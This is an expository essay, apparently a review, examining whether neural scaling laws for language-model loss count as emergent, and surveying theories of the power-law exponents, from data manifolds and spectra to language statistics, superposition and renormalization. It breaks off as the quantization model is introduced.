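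Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of detail that coarse-graining can discard. Some differences die out after a few steps, while others spread without limit through the row but never change the coarse-grained state. The second kind occurs in rule 146 when a starting block is replaced with another that also counts as white.

Neural networks seem to have details of the second kind. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites experiments in which changing one starting parameter by about 10⁻¹⁰ had the same effect as choosing new starting values for all of them. Training then ends with different parameters but nearly the same loss. Havlík takes this sensitivity as a sign that networks are chaotic systems, like the weather. That may be true of the parameters, but it doesn't follow that the networks' large-scale behaviour is hard to predict.

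In the same work on automata, Israeli and Goldenfeld found that rule 110 can be coarse-grained to rule 0, under which every cell turns white after one step and stays white. They did this by colouring a coarse cell black only for a five-cell sequence that rule 110 can never produce. The coarse law is exact but gives almost no information about rule 110. They also argue that the chance of finding some valid coarse description approaches certainty as the blocks get larger. If so, the existence of a simple large-scale law is weak evidence of anything special. It matters more whether the law preserves the features we want to predict.

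### Laws protected from detail

The physicist Robert Laughlin treats insensitivity to detail as central to emergence. *Mesoscopic Protection* (Laughlin, 2000) describes superconductivity and similar phenomena as "protected" by principles of large-scale organization and "quite independent of microscopic details". Sound in a crystal is a simpler example. Every crystalline solid carries sound waves, whichever atoms it consists of, because its atoms have settled into a regular lattice that resists being stretched and sheared over long distances. This principle of organization explains both why the sound waves exist and why their existence doesn't depend on the choice of atoms.

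The loss law shows some insensitivity to underlying details, at least within one family of architectures, but there is no known principle for predicting which details must be irrelevant. Some collective effects in physics are also exact enough for laboratories to use them to measure fundamental constants, while the fitted constants of the loss law are far less exact.

Protection also makes it harder to infer the microscopic details. Any crystal carries sound, so hearing sound reveals little about the atoms. Similarly, if the loss law were independent of what happens inside a network, the loss would be poor evidence about what happens there.

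### Definitions that require irreducibility or surprise

Other definitions make emergence depend on a gap between the parts and the whole. Baker's *Emergence and Simulation* quotes the philosopher Mark Bedau's 1997 definition, under which a large-scale state is weakly emergent if it follows from the microscopic rules and the external conditions "but only by simulation". The usual illustration is the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton in which cells live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. One generally has to run a complicated starting pattern to find out what becomes of it. Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* presents weak emergence as an account of what complexity scientists already mean by "emergence".

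The final loss of a large training run currently fits this definition. The only known way to derive it from the network, the text and the training algorithm is to carry out the training. A scaling law offers a shortcut, but researchers fit it to smaller runs rather than derive it from the rules. Using one is like predicting how a Game of Life will end after watching how many others ended.

If a theorist derived the loss law from the training algorithm and the statistics of text, the loss would no longer be weakly emergent under Bedau's definition, because simulation would no longer be the only way to predict it. The same derivation would give the law the same standing as the gas law and strengthen the case for calling it an effective theory. The missing derivation therefore counts for emergence under Bedau's definition but against it in the effective-theory view.

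*Strengthening Weak Emergence* defends Bedau's idea against critics who object that "non-derivability" describes the state of human knowledge and not the system itself. Unlike these critics, Havlík argues that the large-scale behaviour of neural networks cannot be derived analytically from the activity of the neurons, and he treats emergent phenomena in general as "brute empirical facts". This seems premature for the loss law, because theorists have been looking for a derivation for only a few years, and failure to find one so far does not prove that none exists.

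A test for emergence from artificial life, the field that simulates lifelike systems on computers, explicitly requires surprise. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère noted that the field had many claimed cases of emergence but no agreed definition of it. They proposed three conditions for certifying a case. First, a designer builds the system by specifying local interactions between its components. Second, an observer who knows the design describes the system's global behaviour in a different language. Third, the observer finds the link between the two descriptions surprising.

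Because people are easily surprised, Ronald and Sipper (2001) later refined the third condition to ask how much effort the observer needs to connect the two descriptions. By this test, the loss law has a good case for being emergent. Engineers specify how each parameter changes at each step, that specification contains no power law, and six years of work have not fully connected the two. However, the surprise is only that the law exists, since companies rely on it precisely because the next model's loss is predictable.

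### The case for emergence, step by step

The argument that the loss law is emergent in the effective-law sense runs as follows:

1. The aggregate loss is a macroscopic quantity, an average over many tokens that depends on all of a network's parameters together.
2. Within a family of similar networks, three variables (model size, data and compute) predict this loss.
3. Given those variables, the values of the individual parameters add almost nothing to the prediction.
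4. A law that predicts from a few coarse-grained variables and screens off microscopic detail is an effective theory.
5. Where there is an effective theory of this kind, there is emergence.
6. Therefore the loss law is emergent.

No single work discussed here makes this whole argument. The first two premises come from Simon and colleagues, who write that the loss of a network within one architectural family depends on "only three scalar variables". The third rests on the experiments with shape, random seeds and rescaled training curves. The fourth and fifth adapt the complexity-science account of Krakauer and colleagues, who would not accept the conclusion.

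The second premise overstates the number of variables. Compute is roughly six times the product of parameters and tokens, so any two of the three determine the third. This doesn't weaken the argument, because a law with fewer free variables compresses more.

The fourth premise has a larger problem. Temperature is an average over the molecules, so it changes when they speed up. The number of parameters is a count that training doesn't change, so a freshly initialized network that predicts text no better than chance has the same *N* as a fully trained one. *N* and *D* are more like the volume of the box and the amount of gas, which an experimenter sets. The loss does depend on the values of the parameters, but it is the quantity the law predicts. The law therefore relates two external settings to one outcome without any intermediate variable that summarizes the network's internal state.

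### Why Krakauer and colleagues would object

Krakauer and colleagues describe the "minimum and necessary signature" of emergence as a coarse-graining of observations and a compressed description that still predicts. The loss law has this signature if we read coarse-graining generously. But they call the signature necessary, not sufficient, so the fifth premise remains unsupported.

If screening off microscopic details were enough for emergence, every working machine would be emergent and the word would be of little use. Engineers always build machines so that irrelevant microscopic details don't affect the result. A calculator, for example, gives the same sum whichever electrons carry the current. Krakauer and colleagues therefore add five conditions and say that the term usually applies when at least some of them hold.

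The first condition, scaling, requires that adding more parts of the same kind produces a new internal organization with a simpler description, so a scaling law does not automatically satisfy it. The second, criticality, requires a rapid or discontinuous change, like the freezing of water, that also brings a new organization. The third, compression, requires the system itself to form compressed representations and use them. The fourth, novel bases, requires the system to discover a small internal "alphabet" from which it can build many patterns. The fifth, generalization, requires abilities gained on one task to help with different ones.

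The loss law gives no evidence for the first two conditions. A pure power law has the same form at every scale, so no size marks the start of something new. This is why Krakauer and colleagues use scale-invariant laws as a baseline. A change in exponent at some size could signal that the network had reorganized.

Krakauer and colleagues don't consider a bend in the loss curve enough to show emergence either. In double descent, the loss on unseen data first falls as a network grows, then rises, and then falls again. They reject other researchers' proposal that this is a case of emergence, because ordinary linear regression can do the same. They are more impressed by unpublished work in which Guth and Ménard found that the peak of the curve coincided with a qualitative change in the statistics of the network's weights, because this links an external change to an internal one. A language model's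 loss curve also bends as it approaches its irreducible floor, but the floor is a property of the text, so the bend requires no reorganization inside the network.

The third and fourth conditions concern the inside of the network, which the loss law doesn't describe. Krakauer and colleagues offer a possible example of compression in a small transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found what looked like a compressed representation of the board inside it. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious about this example because another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and the evidence that the network used it to choose legal moves was weak. The example involved no increase in scale, so emergence in their sense and a scaling law can each occur without the other.

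The loss law does best on the condition of generalization. Kaplan and colleagues found that models trained on one collection of web text also improved in a regular way on books and Wikipedia. However, predicting a Wikipedia page is the same task as predicting a web page, and Krakauer and colleagues mean generalization to situations that differ qualitatively from the training.

A further objection to calling the loss law emergent concerns where a system's structure comes from. In "knowledge-out" emergence, complicated behaviour arises from simple parts following simple rules. For example, when enough silicon and oxygen atoms bond under high pressure, they form quartz, which produces a voltage if squeezed, although nobody designed or selected it to do so. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system takes in large amounts of structure from a complicated environment, as brains, economies and language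 models do. Training adjusts every parameter of a language model individually to fit an enormous quantity of text, so order that looks spontaneous may have been copied from the text.

Krakauer and colleagues accept that emergence can occur in knowledge-in systems. For example, a flock of birds avoids obstacles as a group because each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to them. But a claim of emergence must identify both the local mechanism and the global property, and they say that external behaviour alone cannot establish it. A table of losses describes external behaviour, so it is not enough by itself. They add that if extensive training "programs" a global property into a system, people would hardly call the property emergent.

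The objection that training directly lowers the loss applies to the low loss of a single model, not to the pattern across models. No developer trains a billion-parameter network so that its loss lines up with those of smaller networks on log-log axes. Developers try only to make the loss of each run as low as possible, and the straight line is a by-product. The line is therefore untargeted, like the voltage of quartz, although it might still come from regularities in the text and so be knowledge-in.

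The demand for internal variables is harder to answer. It would disqualify any law that links the settings of a training run to its result, however accurate the law. One could fairly reply that Krakauer and colleagues are defining the emergence of abilities and internal representations, not of a law about average loss. In that case, though, the loss law is no evidence for the kind of emergence they care about.

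### Thermodynamics without a complete set of variables

The comparison with physical laws is better supported than the word "emergent". The loss law uses few variables and, within one family of architectures, doesn't depend on most details. Simon and colleagues group it with Boyle's and Kepler's laws for these reasons. Their list supports the claim that the law deserves an explanation, but it doesn't establish emergence, because Kepler's laws describe a handful of planets and do not average over many parts. The loss follows a simple law, but Simon and colleagues warn that most macroscopic quantities in deep learning do not, or at least don't seem to until someone plots them against the right variable.

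Simon and colleagues conclude that the loss law has not yet been derived because neural networks are complex, not because they are opaque. Every parameter and update of a network can be inspected, whereas Boyle could not observe molecules. Another regularity on their list has been partly derived. When a network trains on all its data at once with a learning rate η, the steepest curvature of its loss surface typically rises to about 2/η and stays near that value.

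Part of the explanation is simple. In a direction with curvature *a*, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − η*a*, so once *a* exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. Theorists have also worked out how the shape of the loss surface pushes the curvature back down, but they still lack a quantitative account of why it rises in realistic networks. They have no comparable explanation for the exponents of the loss law that works across realistic settings.

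The gas law and the loss law also behave differently as the system becomes infinitely large. Physicists derive the gas law in the limit of infinitely many particles at a fixed density, where the relation between pressure, density and temperature still holds. In Hoffmann and colleagues' equation, the terms for finite model size and finite data vanish as *N* and *D* go to infinity, leaving only the irreducible loss. The scaling law therefore describes how far finite networks fall short of the limit, and the closer analogy in physics may be the corrections that apply to small samples of matter. Simon and colleagues note that making networks infinite while holding the data fixed doesn't reproduce the scaling across model sizes, and that theorists probably have to let both grow together.

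Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, tried to find thermodynamic quantities in the training process itself. They imagine the loss surface as a river valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Their simplified model has one coordinate *y* along the river and one coordinate *x* across it:

ℓ(*x*, *y*) = *c*(*y*) + ½*a*(*y*)*x*²

Training drifts slowly along the river, lowering *c*(*y*), and bounces quickly between the sides because each step uses a random sample of text. If the sampling noise has size σ and the learning rate η is small, the average of *x*² settles at ησ²/(2*a*). Multiplying by ½*a* gives the average loss due to bouncing, ησ²/4. This doesn't depend on the steepness *a*, so steep and shallow valleys contribute equally.

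Liu and colleagues compare this to the equipartition theorem in physics, under which vibrating parts in thermal equilibrium have the same average energy however stiff their springs are. The learning rate corresponds to temperature, and the rate at which the loss rises with the learning rate corresponds to heat capacity. They also draw parallels with heat conduction and the laws of thermodynamics. Some of these parallels are looser than others. For example, their version of the first law amounts to splitting the loss into a river part and a valley part, and they acknowledge that the split alone gives no numbers.

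They tested the main prediction on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) by lowering the learning rate at the end of training to a range of final values, η. For the larger values, the loss followed the line 3.145 + 110η, so stopping at 0.0006 instead of 0.0003 would raise the loss by 0.033 nats. At very small values, the loss rose again instead of following the line. They attributed this to cooling the system too fast for it to stay in equilibrium. From the slope, they estimated that about 5 million directions, or 4% of the parameters, behave like valley walls. I would not give that estimate much weight, because it depends on a formula for a simplified training algorithm rather than the one they used for the model.

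The straight line is decent evidence that the learning rate acts like a temperature within a limited range. This is a problem for the gas-law comparison of Kaplan and colleagues, because the loss law doesn't include this temperature. Two runs with equal *N* and *D* can end at different losses because one stopped at a higher learning rate. The loss law can omit the learning rate only because developers tune it beforehand.

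Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, ask exactly when a small set of variables can predict the course of training, and contrast this with scaling laws, which describe performance at the end of a sufficiently long run. Their smallest example has two parameters, *a* and *w*, and an output *u* = *aw* that should equal 2. A network with *a* = *w* = 1 and one with *a* = 2 and *w* = ½ both output 1, so they have the same error and the same loss. But the output improves at a speed proportional to *a*² + *w*², which is 2 for the first network and 4.25 for the second. The loss alone therefore doesn't determine what the loss will be a moment later.

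Adding *a*² + *w*² as a second variable solves the problem, because the current values of the two variables together predict their future values. But this doesn't simplify the description, since two variables have replaced two parameters. Wang and colleagues prove that a set of large-scale variables is closed in this sense only if the variables change at the same rate under all parameter settings that give them the same values. For useful coarse-graining, the set must also stay small as the network grows, and its equations must approach a fixed form.

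Wang and colleagues found a case that meets all these requirements. In a network with 240 neurons and 720 parameters, trained on three examples, they replaced the parameters with 15 averages, which reproduced the network's outputs during training to about one part in 10¹³. When they repeated the calculation for networks of 60 to 1,920 neurons, the deviation from the infinite-network solution shrank as one over the square root of the number of neurons, like the fluctuations of a gas. This is an effective theory of training, derived from the microscopic rules. It holds only while no neuron switches on or off for any of the three examples, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that the same averages work for the smoother neurons common in language models.

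Two samples of helium at the same pressure, volume and temperature also have the same energy, viscosity and speed of sound. No comparable set of variables is known for language models. Wang and colleagues' result suggests that the size of such a set would depend heavily on what it had to predict. Fifteen averages were enough to predict the outputs on three inputs. For a closely related class of networks, they proved that any smooth set of variables that determines the output exactly for every possible input must contain at least two-thirds as many variables as the network has parameters, or 480 for a network of 240 neurons. An approximate description might need fewer variables, and predicting an average loss is far less demanding than predicting everything a network can do.

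## Explanations of the power law from data and network structure

Kaplan and colleagues hoped that someone would find a statistical mechanics underlying the loss law. Theorists have since proposed several, but none is generally accepted. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open research problems, identifies at least three explanations for the scaling that occurs when a single resource is the bottleneck. Most proposed explanations derive the power law from a pattern in the data, while a few derive it from how networks store and process information. The choice between them affects forecasting, because a theory of the exponent also implies where the law should stop holding and whether different training data would change it.

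### Dividing up a curved surface

A photograph of a chair may consist of a million numbers. But if the camera stays at a fixed distance and always points at the chair, only its longitude and latitude around the chair can vary, so all the possible photographs lie on a two-dimensional surface inside a million-dimensional space. Mathematicians call a smooth surface of any dimension a manifold, and the number of independent directions along it is its intrinsic dimension, *d*. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed that a network maps its data to a low-dimensional manifold and uses additional parameters to divide that manifold into smaller regions.

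The exponent follows from a short calculation. Cutting a *d*-dimensional cube into small cubes of side *s* gives *s*^(−*d*) of them. If the number of small cubes is proportional to the number of parameters *N*, then *s* is proportional to *N*^(−1/*d*). Suppose that the network fits a straight-line approximation to the true function inside each small cube. Its error there comes from the function's curvature and is proportional to *s*². The loss above the irreducible loss *E* grows as the square of the error, so

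*L* − *E* ∝ *s*⁴ ∝ *N*^(−4/*d*)

The straight-line assumption suits networks built from ReLU units because these networks compute functions made of straight pieces. A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged.

Halving the side of the cubes takes 2^*d* times as many parameters, which is 4 times as many for the chair but about 10¹⁵ times as many if *d* is 50. A large *d* would explain why the exponents for language are small. It would also explain why the loss falls smoothly over so many orders of magnitude, since even an enormous increase in the number of parameters makes the cubes only slightly smaller.

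Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula on artificial data whose dimension they could control. A randomly initialized "teacher" network computed a function of 2 to 19 inputs, and "student" networks of many sizes learned to imitate it. To estimate *d*, they compared the distances from each data point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours inside the trained student. These two distances tend to be closer to equal in higher dimensions. Across the whole range, 4/α was close to the measured *d*.

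In a more demanding test, they added the outputs of two teachers that used separate inputs, one with a dimension of about three and the other of about five. The measured dimension was roughly the sum of the two, but the exponent matched the value expected from the larger dimension alone, as they had predicted. A student can learn the two parts separately, so the harder part limits its progress.

The theory was less successful for language. The exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a small GPT-2 model. They point out that the theory strictly gives only a minimum exponent, because a function that is simpler than a typical one can be learned faster. A dimension of 90 gives a minimum of 0.044, which is consistent with 0.076 but also with any larger exponent, so this is a weak test. The estimate of *d* is also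 uncertain, because the method is reliable only up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimates higher ones. When Sharma and Kaplan used the 1,024 tokens of a single passage instead of tokens from thousands of passages, they got a dimension of about 7, and they concluded that one number may not describe the structure of text.

The mismatch grows once the irreducible loss is included. The formula describes the loss above this floor, but the exponent of 0.076 comes from an equation that has no term for it. The refitted Chinchilla exponent for model size, 0.35, would imply a dimension between 11 and 12.

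Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to the amount of data. If *D* training examples are scattered over the manifold, the distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks as *D*^(−1/*d*), which again gives an exponent of about 4/*d*. They call this resolution-limited scaling and distinguish it from variance-limited scaling, which occurs when one resource is fixed and the other is plentiful. A small network with abundant data, for example, has almost reached the best loss possible for its size. The remaining gap comes from the random choice of training examples and shrinks as 1/*D* for any kind of data. Bahri and colleagues measured exponents close to one here for several network types and datasets.

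According to *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024), the two kinds of scaling always occur together in the linear models it analyses. The exponent for the bottleneck resource depends on the data and the model, while the exponent for the other resource is one. Large language models are closer to the resolution-limited case, so a universal exponent of one helps little in predicting their loss.

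Bahri and colleagues found a less clear relation between dimension and exponent on real photographs than on data generated by teacher networks. They also merged the classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, into broader categories, which left the exponent for data unchanged. Adding random noise to the photographs of a similar collection had a strong effect on this exponent. We would expect both results if the exponent depends on the structure of the inputs and hardly at all on how they are classified.

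### A power law inherited from the data's spectrum

The same physicists also derived the exponent from the data's spectrum. In a large set of images, one can find the direction in which the images vary most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The variance along the *i*-th direction is its eigenvalue, λ*ᵢ*, and the list of eigenvalues is the spectrum. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) notes that the eigenvalues follow a power law in natural images, in the representations of language models and in the intermediate layers of networks:

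λ*ᵢ* ∝ *i*^(−(1+*a*))

Suppose that a model with *N* parameters learns the *N* directions with the largest eigenvalues and misses the rest. Its loss is then the sum of the missed eigenvalues. Because the eigenvalues follow a power law, this sum is roughly proportional to *N*^(−*a*). If *a* is 0.5, for example, going from 100 directions to 10,000 reduces the loss by a factor of ten. Bahri and colleagues obtained the same exponent for the number of training examples, because *D* examples can determine at most *D* directions.

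This account overlaps with the manifold account. On a *d*-dimensional manifold, the eigenvalues of a smooth function of pairs of points fall at least as fast as *n*^(−(1+*t*/*d*)), where *t* measures the function's smoothness. If they fall at exactly this rate, *a* equals *t*/*d*, and the exponent is again inversely proportional to the dimension.

*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) examines what a network does to the spectrum. In a linear model, the size of the input limits the spectrum. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so a 3,073rd linear feature would add nothing new and the loss would stop improving. Nonlinear features, such as the product of two pixels, add further directions. Maloney, Roberts and Sully consider extending the power-law part of the spectrum in this way to be the essential contribution of nonlinear layers.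 They could solve their model exactly because its features were linear, and they left a full calculation of the extension to later work. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* addresses a closely related problem, which is what happens to a power-law spectrum when data passes through a random layer with nonlinear units.

*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) replaces directions with separate patterns, like the skills in the quantization model. The *k*-th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to *k*^(−*s*), and the model learns the common patterns first. A pattern is likely to appear among *D* examples only if its frequency is above about 1/*D*, which is true of roughly the first *D*^(1/*s*) patterns. The loss above the floor is proportional to the total frequency of the remaining patterns, and therefore to *D*^(−(*s*−1)/*s*). If *s* is 1.5, this excess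 loss falls as *D*^(−1/3). Requiring a pattern to appear several times before the model learns it changes the coefficient but not the exponent.

Zou and colleagues compare their task to deriving thermodynamics from statistical mechanics. The comparison is generous, because the derivation of the gas law starts from molecules whose existence and motion physicists can check separately. Zou and colleagues assume that the patterns are independent and that their frequencies follow a power law. Their result therefore explains how a power law in the data produces one in the loss, but not why the data follow a power law.

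Most of the spectral calculations describe models with fixed features trained to minimize squared error, whereas language models learn their features and minimize cross-entropy. Bahri and colleagues found that learned features scale noticeably better than random ones, so an exponent calculated from the spectrum of fixed features may be too low.

### Predicting the exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues claim in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) to have the first theory that predicts a modern language model's scaling exponent from measurements of natural text. The theory covers only scaling with data, in models large enough that their size doesn't limit performance.

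One explanation is that more training text lets a model use words from further back to predict the next one. In "The keys that I left on the kitchen table were missing", "keys" helps predict "were" even though seven words separate them. A model can learn such a connection only if the training text contains enough examples to distinguish it from coincidence.

Two measurable quantities turn this idea into a formula. Let *H*ₙ be the average surprise of an ideal predictor that sees only the previous *n* tokens. It falls towards a limit, *H*∞, which is the irreducible loss, and the exponent γ sets how fast:

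*H*ₙ − *H*∞ ∝ *n*^(−γ)

The other quantity, β, describes how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens as the distance between them grows. For every pair of tokens, one counts how often the second appears *n* tokens after the first and subtracts the number expected by chance. The largest singular value of the resulting table, which measures the strongest correlation, falls as *n*^(−β).

Counts from a text of *D* tokens contain random errors proportional to *D*^(−1/2). A correlation stands out from this noise only if *n*^(−β) is larger than about *D*^(−1/2), so the greatest usable distance, *n*\*, grows as *D*^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, its loss is close to that of the ideal predictor with *n*\* tokens of context:

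*L* − *H*∞ ∝ (*n*\*)^(−γ) ∝ *D*^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both quantities in TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
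| Growth in usable distance with ten times the text | 3.7-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Fall in loss above the floor with ten times the text | 35% | 28% |

They then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text, and the slopes of the loss curves agreed with the predictions. On WikiText, the 95% confidence interval for the measured exponent overlapped the predicted range when they used all 8 points of the curve, and on TinyStories when they used up to 10 of the first 12. They also plotted a separate loss curve for each context length *n*. When they divided the amount of data by *n*^(2β) and multiplied the loss by *n*^γ, the curves nearly coincided. This is stronger evidence than a matching slope because it tests the proposed mechanism at every distance.

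The phrase "no free parameters" overstates how independent the prediction is, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained language models. They couldn't get *H*ₙ directly by counting, since the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. The team reduced the risk of circularity by repeating the measurement with several architectures, including some that are not transformers, and got consistent values. They also had to assume that a model's errors within the usable distance shrink faster than the overall loss, and they confirmed this for distances of up to 12 tokens on TinyStories.

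The two predicted exponents differ by only about 1.6 times their combined standard error, so the experiments support the formula but do not establish that these two kinds of text have different exponents. The usable distance in the experiments is also only a few tens of tokens in the largest runs, whereas commercial models can take in more than 100,000 tokens at once.

### Power laws that come from the network

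Other theories attribute the exponents to the network. A language model represents a feature, such as the past tense or a mention of France, as a direction in a space with *m* dimensions, where *m* is the network's width. Only *m* directions can be at right angles to each other, but models represent far more features than that, which researchers call superposition. The directions therefore have to overlap, so a feature that is present slightly activates others that are not.

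The average squared overlap between randomly chosen directions in *m* dimensions is 1/*m*, so doubling the width halves the interference and the part of the loss that it causes. This calculation does not depend on the spectrum of the data. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) reports that superposition produces a power law in model size for a wide range of data structures.

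Liu and Gore add two more mechanisms. They argue that the layers of a language model make similar small corrections whose errors partly average out, so the loss due to limited depth falls as one over the number of layers, ℓ. Training time comes in through the softmax function, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities. As predictions become more certain, softmax weakens the signal for further learning in such a way that the loss falls as the one-third power of training time. When each step uses new text, the amount of data can stand in for time:

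*L* = *c*_D/*D*^(1/3) + *c*ₘ/*m* + *c*ℓ/ℓ + *L*₀

The last term, *L*₀, is the irreducible loss. The number of parameters, *N*, is about 12*m*²ℓ, so if width and depth grow in proportion, *N* grows as *m*³. The sum of the two middle terms then falls as *N*^(−1/3).

The evidence for the time exponent is fairly good. When Liu and Gore let it vary in fits to four Pythia models, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37. The evidence on width and depth is weaker. For Pythia, they fitted three constants to the estimated final losses of just six models. Width and depth also tend to increase together within a model family, which makes their effects hard to separate. In Farseer, another published family, the ratio between them is constant, so their effects cannot be separated. Liu and Gore also left out some Chinchilla runs that had too little training and clearly departed from the formula. This is defensible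 for a law meant to hold only after long training, but it makes agreement easier to find. They present fixed exponents as a plausible hypothesis that needs further verification.

### Random walks and two kinds of universality

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data need to contain a power law. They made a graph with 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 links placed at random. At every step, a walker moves to one of the current node's neighbours, chosen with equal probability. The sequence of visited nodes serves as the text, and a small transformer has to predict the next node. Because the walker has about 13 neighbours to choose from, the irreducible loss is about 2.6 nats.

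Neither the number of links per node nor the spectrum of the graph follows a power law, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially. The transformers' loss still fell towards its floor as a power law, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. The average squared error of an exponential fit was about 7 times larger for model size and 24 times larger for data.

Power-law data are therefore unnecessary for a power-law loss. Even a simple program that estimated each probability by counting how often the walker took each link would show one, with an excess loss that fell as 1/*D*, as in variance-limited scaling. The transformers' exponent of 0.75 is lower and has not yet been explained. The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues can't explain it, because the next node depends only on the current one, so a longer context is useless and all the excess loss comes from imperfect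 use of a single token.

Barkeshli and colleagues also simplified real language in stages. They trained transformers on text generated by four-, two- and one-layer language models, and finally on text in which each word depended only on the one before it. The exponent for model size changed steadily as the text became simpler, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. These experiments support Liu and Gore's claim that a power-law loss doesn't require power-law data, but are evidence against fixed exponents, at least for model size.

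Physicists explain the universality of exponents with the renormalization group. They average over the smallest details of a system, rescale what remains so that it looks like the original, and repeat. They call differences between systems irrelevant if they shrink with every repetition. Magnets made of different materials share exponents because the differences between them are irrelevant.

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, applied the method to very wide networks with a small nonlinear correction. They assumed that the data have a power-law spectrum, with the *k*th eigenvalue proportional to *k*^(−(1+*a*)). The number of directions with eigenvalues large enough to be learnable from *D* examples grows as *D*^(1/(1+*a*)). If *a* is 1, a hundred times as much data makes ten times as many directions learnable. The unlearnable directions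 correspond to the small details, and the calculation removes them step by step.

In ordinary physics, a single number, the scaling dimension, determines whether a correction grows or shrinks during this process. Peraza Coppola and colleagues found that their nonlinear correction has no such number, because the directions are discrete and the correction couples all of them at once. Its effect can therefore grow at different rates in different parts of the calculation, so they describe it with a range, which they call a scaling interval. For the corrections they studied, networks that behave differently on small datasets become more alike as the amount of data increases, and all of them approach the behaviour of an infinitely wide network.

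This is a form of universality, but the exponent *a* still comes from the data and the architecture. Researchers use "universality" in two senses. For Cagnetta and colleagues, a universality class is a set of architectures that share an exponent on any given text, though that exponent can change from one text to another. Liu and Gore mean that the exponents also stay the same when the text changes. A result showing that different networks have the same exponent on the same data therefore supports both positions. On the renormalization-group calculation, Peraza Coppola and colleagues admit that nobody has defined "scale" for data or models as precisely as physicists have for magnets.

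Liu and Gore suggest that both sides may be right about different stages of training. The exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues predict, 0.14 to 0.19, would apply early, while a model still spreads its predictions over many tokens. The exponent would rise to one third later, when the model's predictions are more certain. This would explain why both fits to the Chinchilla models gave a higher exponent for data than the one derived from language statistics. But the studies also differ in data, model size and method, so they don't show that the exponent changes within one series of models.

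### Where the line should bend

The accounts disagree most clearly about what happens beyond the largest model or dataset tested.

| Account | Where the trend should change | Effect of different training data |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold | When further progress requires resolving additional dimensions | A different dimension gives a different exponent |
| Spectrum | Where the power law in the spectrum ends | A different spectrum gives a different exponent |
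| Language statistics | When the usable distance fills the context window, or correlations start to fall at a different rate | Different values of γ and β give a different exponent |
| Superposition, depth and softmax | When training passes from its early to its late stage | The coefficients change and the exponents stay the same |

All four explanations also allow for the gradual flattening as the loss approaches its floor. Sharma and Kaplan describe how a manifold could cause the curve to flatten earlier. A manifold shaped like a pancake is effectively two-dimensional for a model too coarse to resolve its thickness. If a larger model can improve only by resolving the thickness too, *d* rises from two to three, the exponent falls, and the loss improves more slowly than one would predict from the smaller models.

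Cagnetta and colleagues found that correlations in WikiText fall at one rate up to a distance of about 32 tokens and at another rate beyond it, which could cause a bend in the loss curve. They used only the first rate because the distance their models could use lay in that range. At that rate, 100,000 times as much text would extend a usable distance of 30 tokens to about 14,000, far past the range where the measured β holds. If γ stays the same, the loss will fall faster than the small experiments suggest if β is smaller at long distances, and more slowly if β is larger.

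The size of the exponent matters greatly over such ranges. A thousandfold increase in data leaves 10% of the data penalty if the exponent is one third, 28% if it is 0.185 and 38% if it is 0.141. Changing the coefficient has a more limited effect. With an exponent of one third, better data that lowered the coefficient by 10% would, at any scale, help as much as having about 37% more data, whereas the benefit of better data that raised the exponent would grow with the dataset.

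A good fit to one series of models doesn't show which account is right, because several accounts can produce the same exponent. Zou and colleagues' patterns give an exponent of one third if *s* is 1.5, and Liu and Gore's softmax mechanism gives one third whatever the text. Training otherwise identical models on texts with very different values of γ and β would distinguish Liu and Gore's account from the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues. The slopes should differ by a predictable amount if Cagnetta and colleagues are right, but they should all approach one third after enough training if Liu and Gore are right.

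## How separately learned skills add up to a smooth loss curve

Theories based on manifolds, spectra or correlations in text explain why the average loss falls smoothly, but not why a model's score on addition can stay near zero and then jump. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that both happen because a network learns skills one at a time. In their account, the loss curve looks smooth because it averages over many small jumps.

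### The quantization model

The name refers to Max Planck's 1900 assumption that energy comes in discrete packets, or quanta. In a network, a quantum is an indivisible skill or piece of knowledge, such as continuing a numerical sequence. The model assumes that a network either has a skill or lacks it, that networks learn the most frequently used skills first, and that the frequencies of use follow a power law.

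Number the skills *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, from the most used to the least used. In the simplest version, each token depends on exactly one skill, and the *k*-th skill helps with a fraction *p*ₖ of all tokens:

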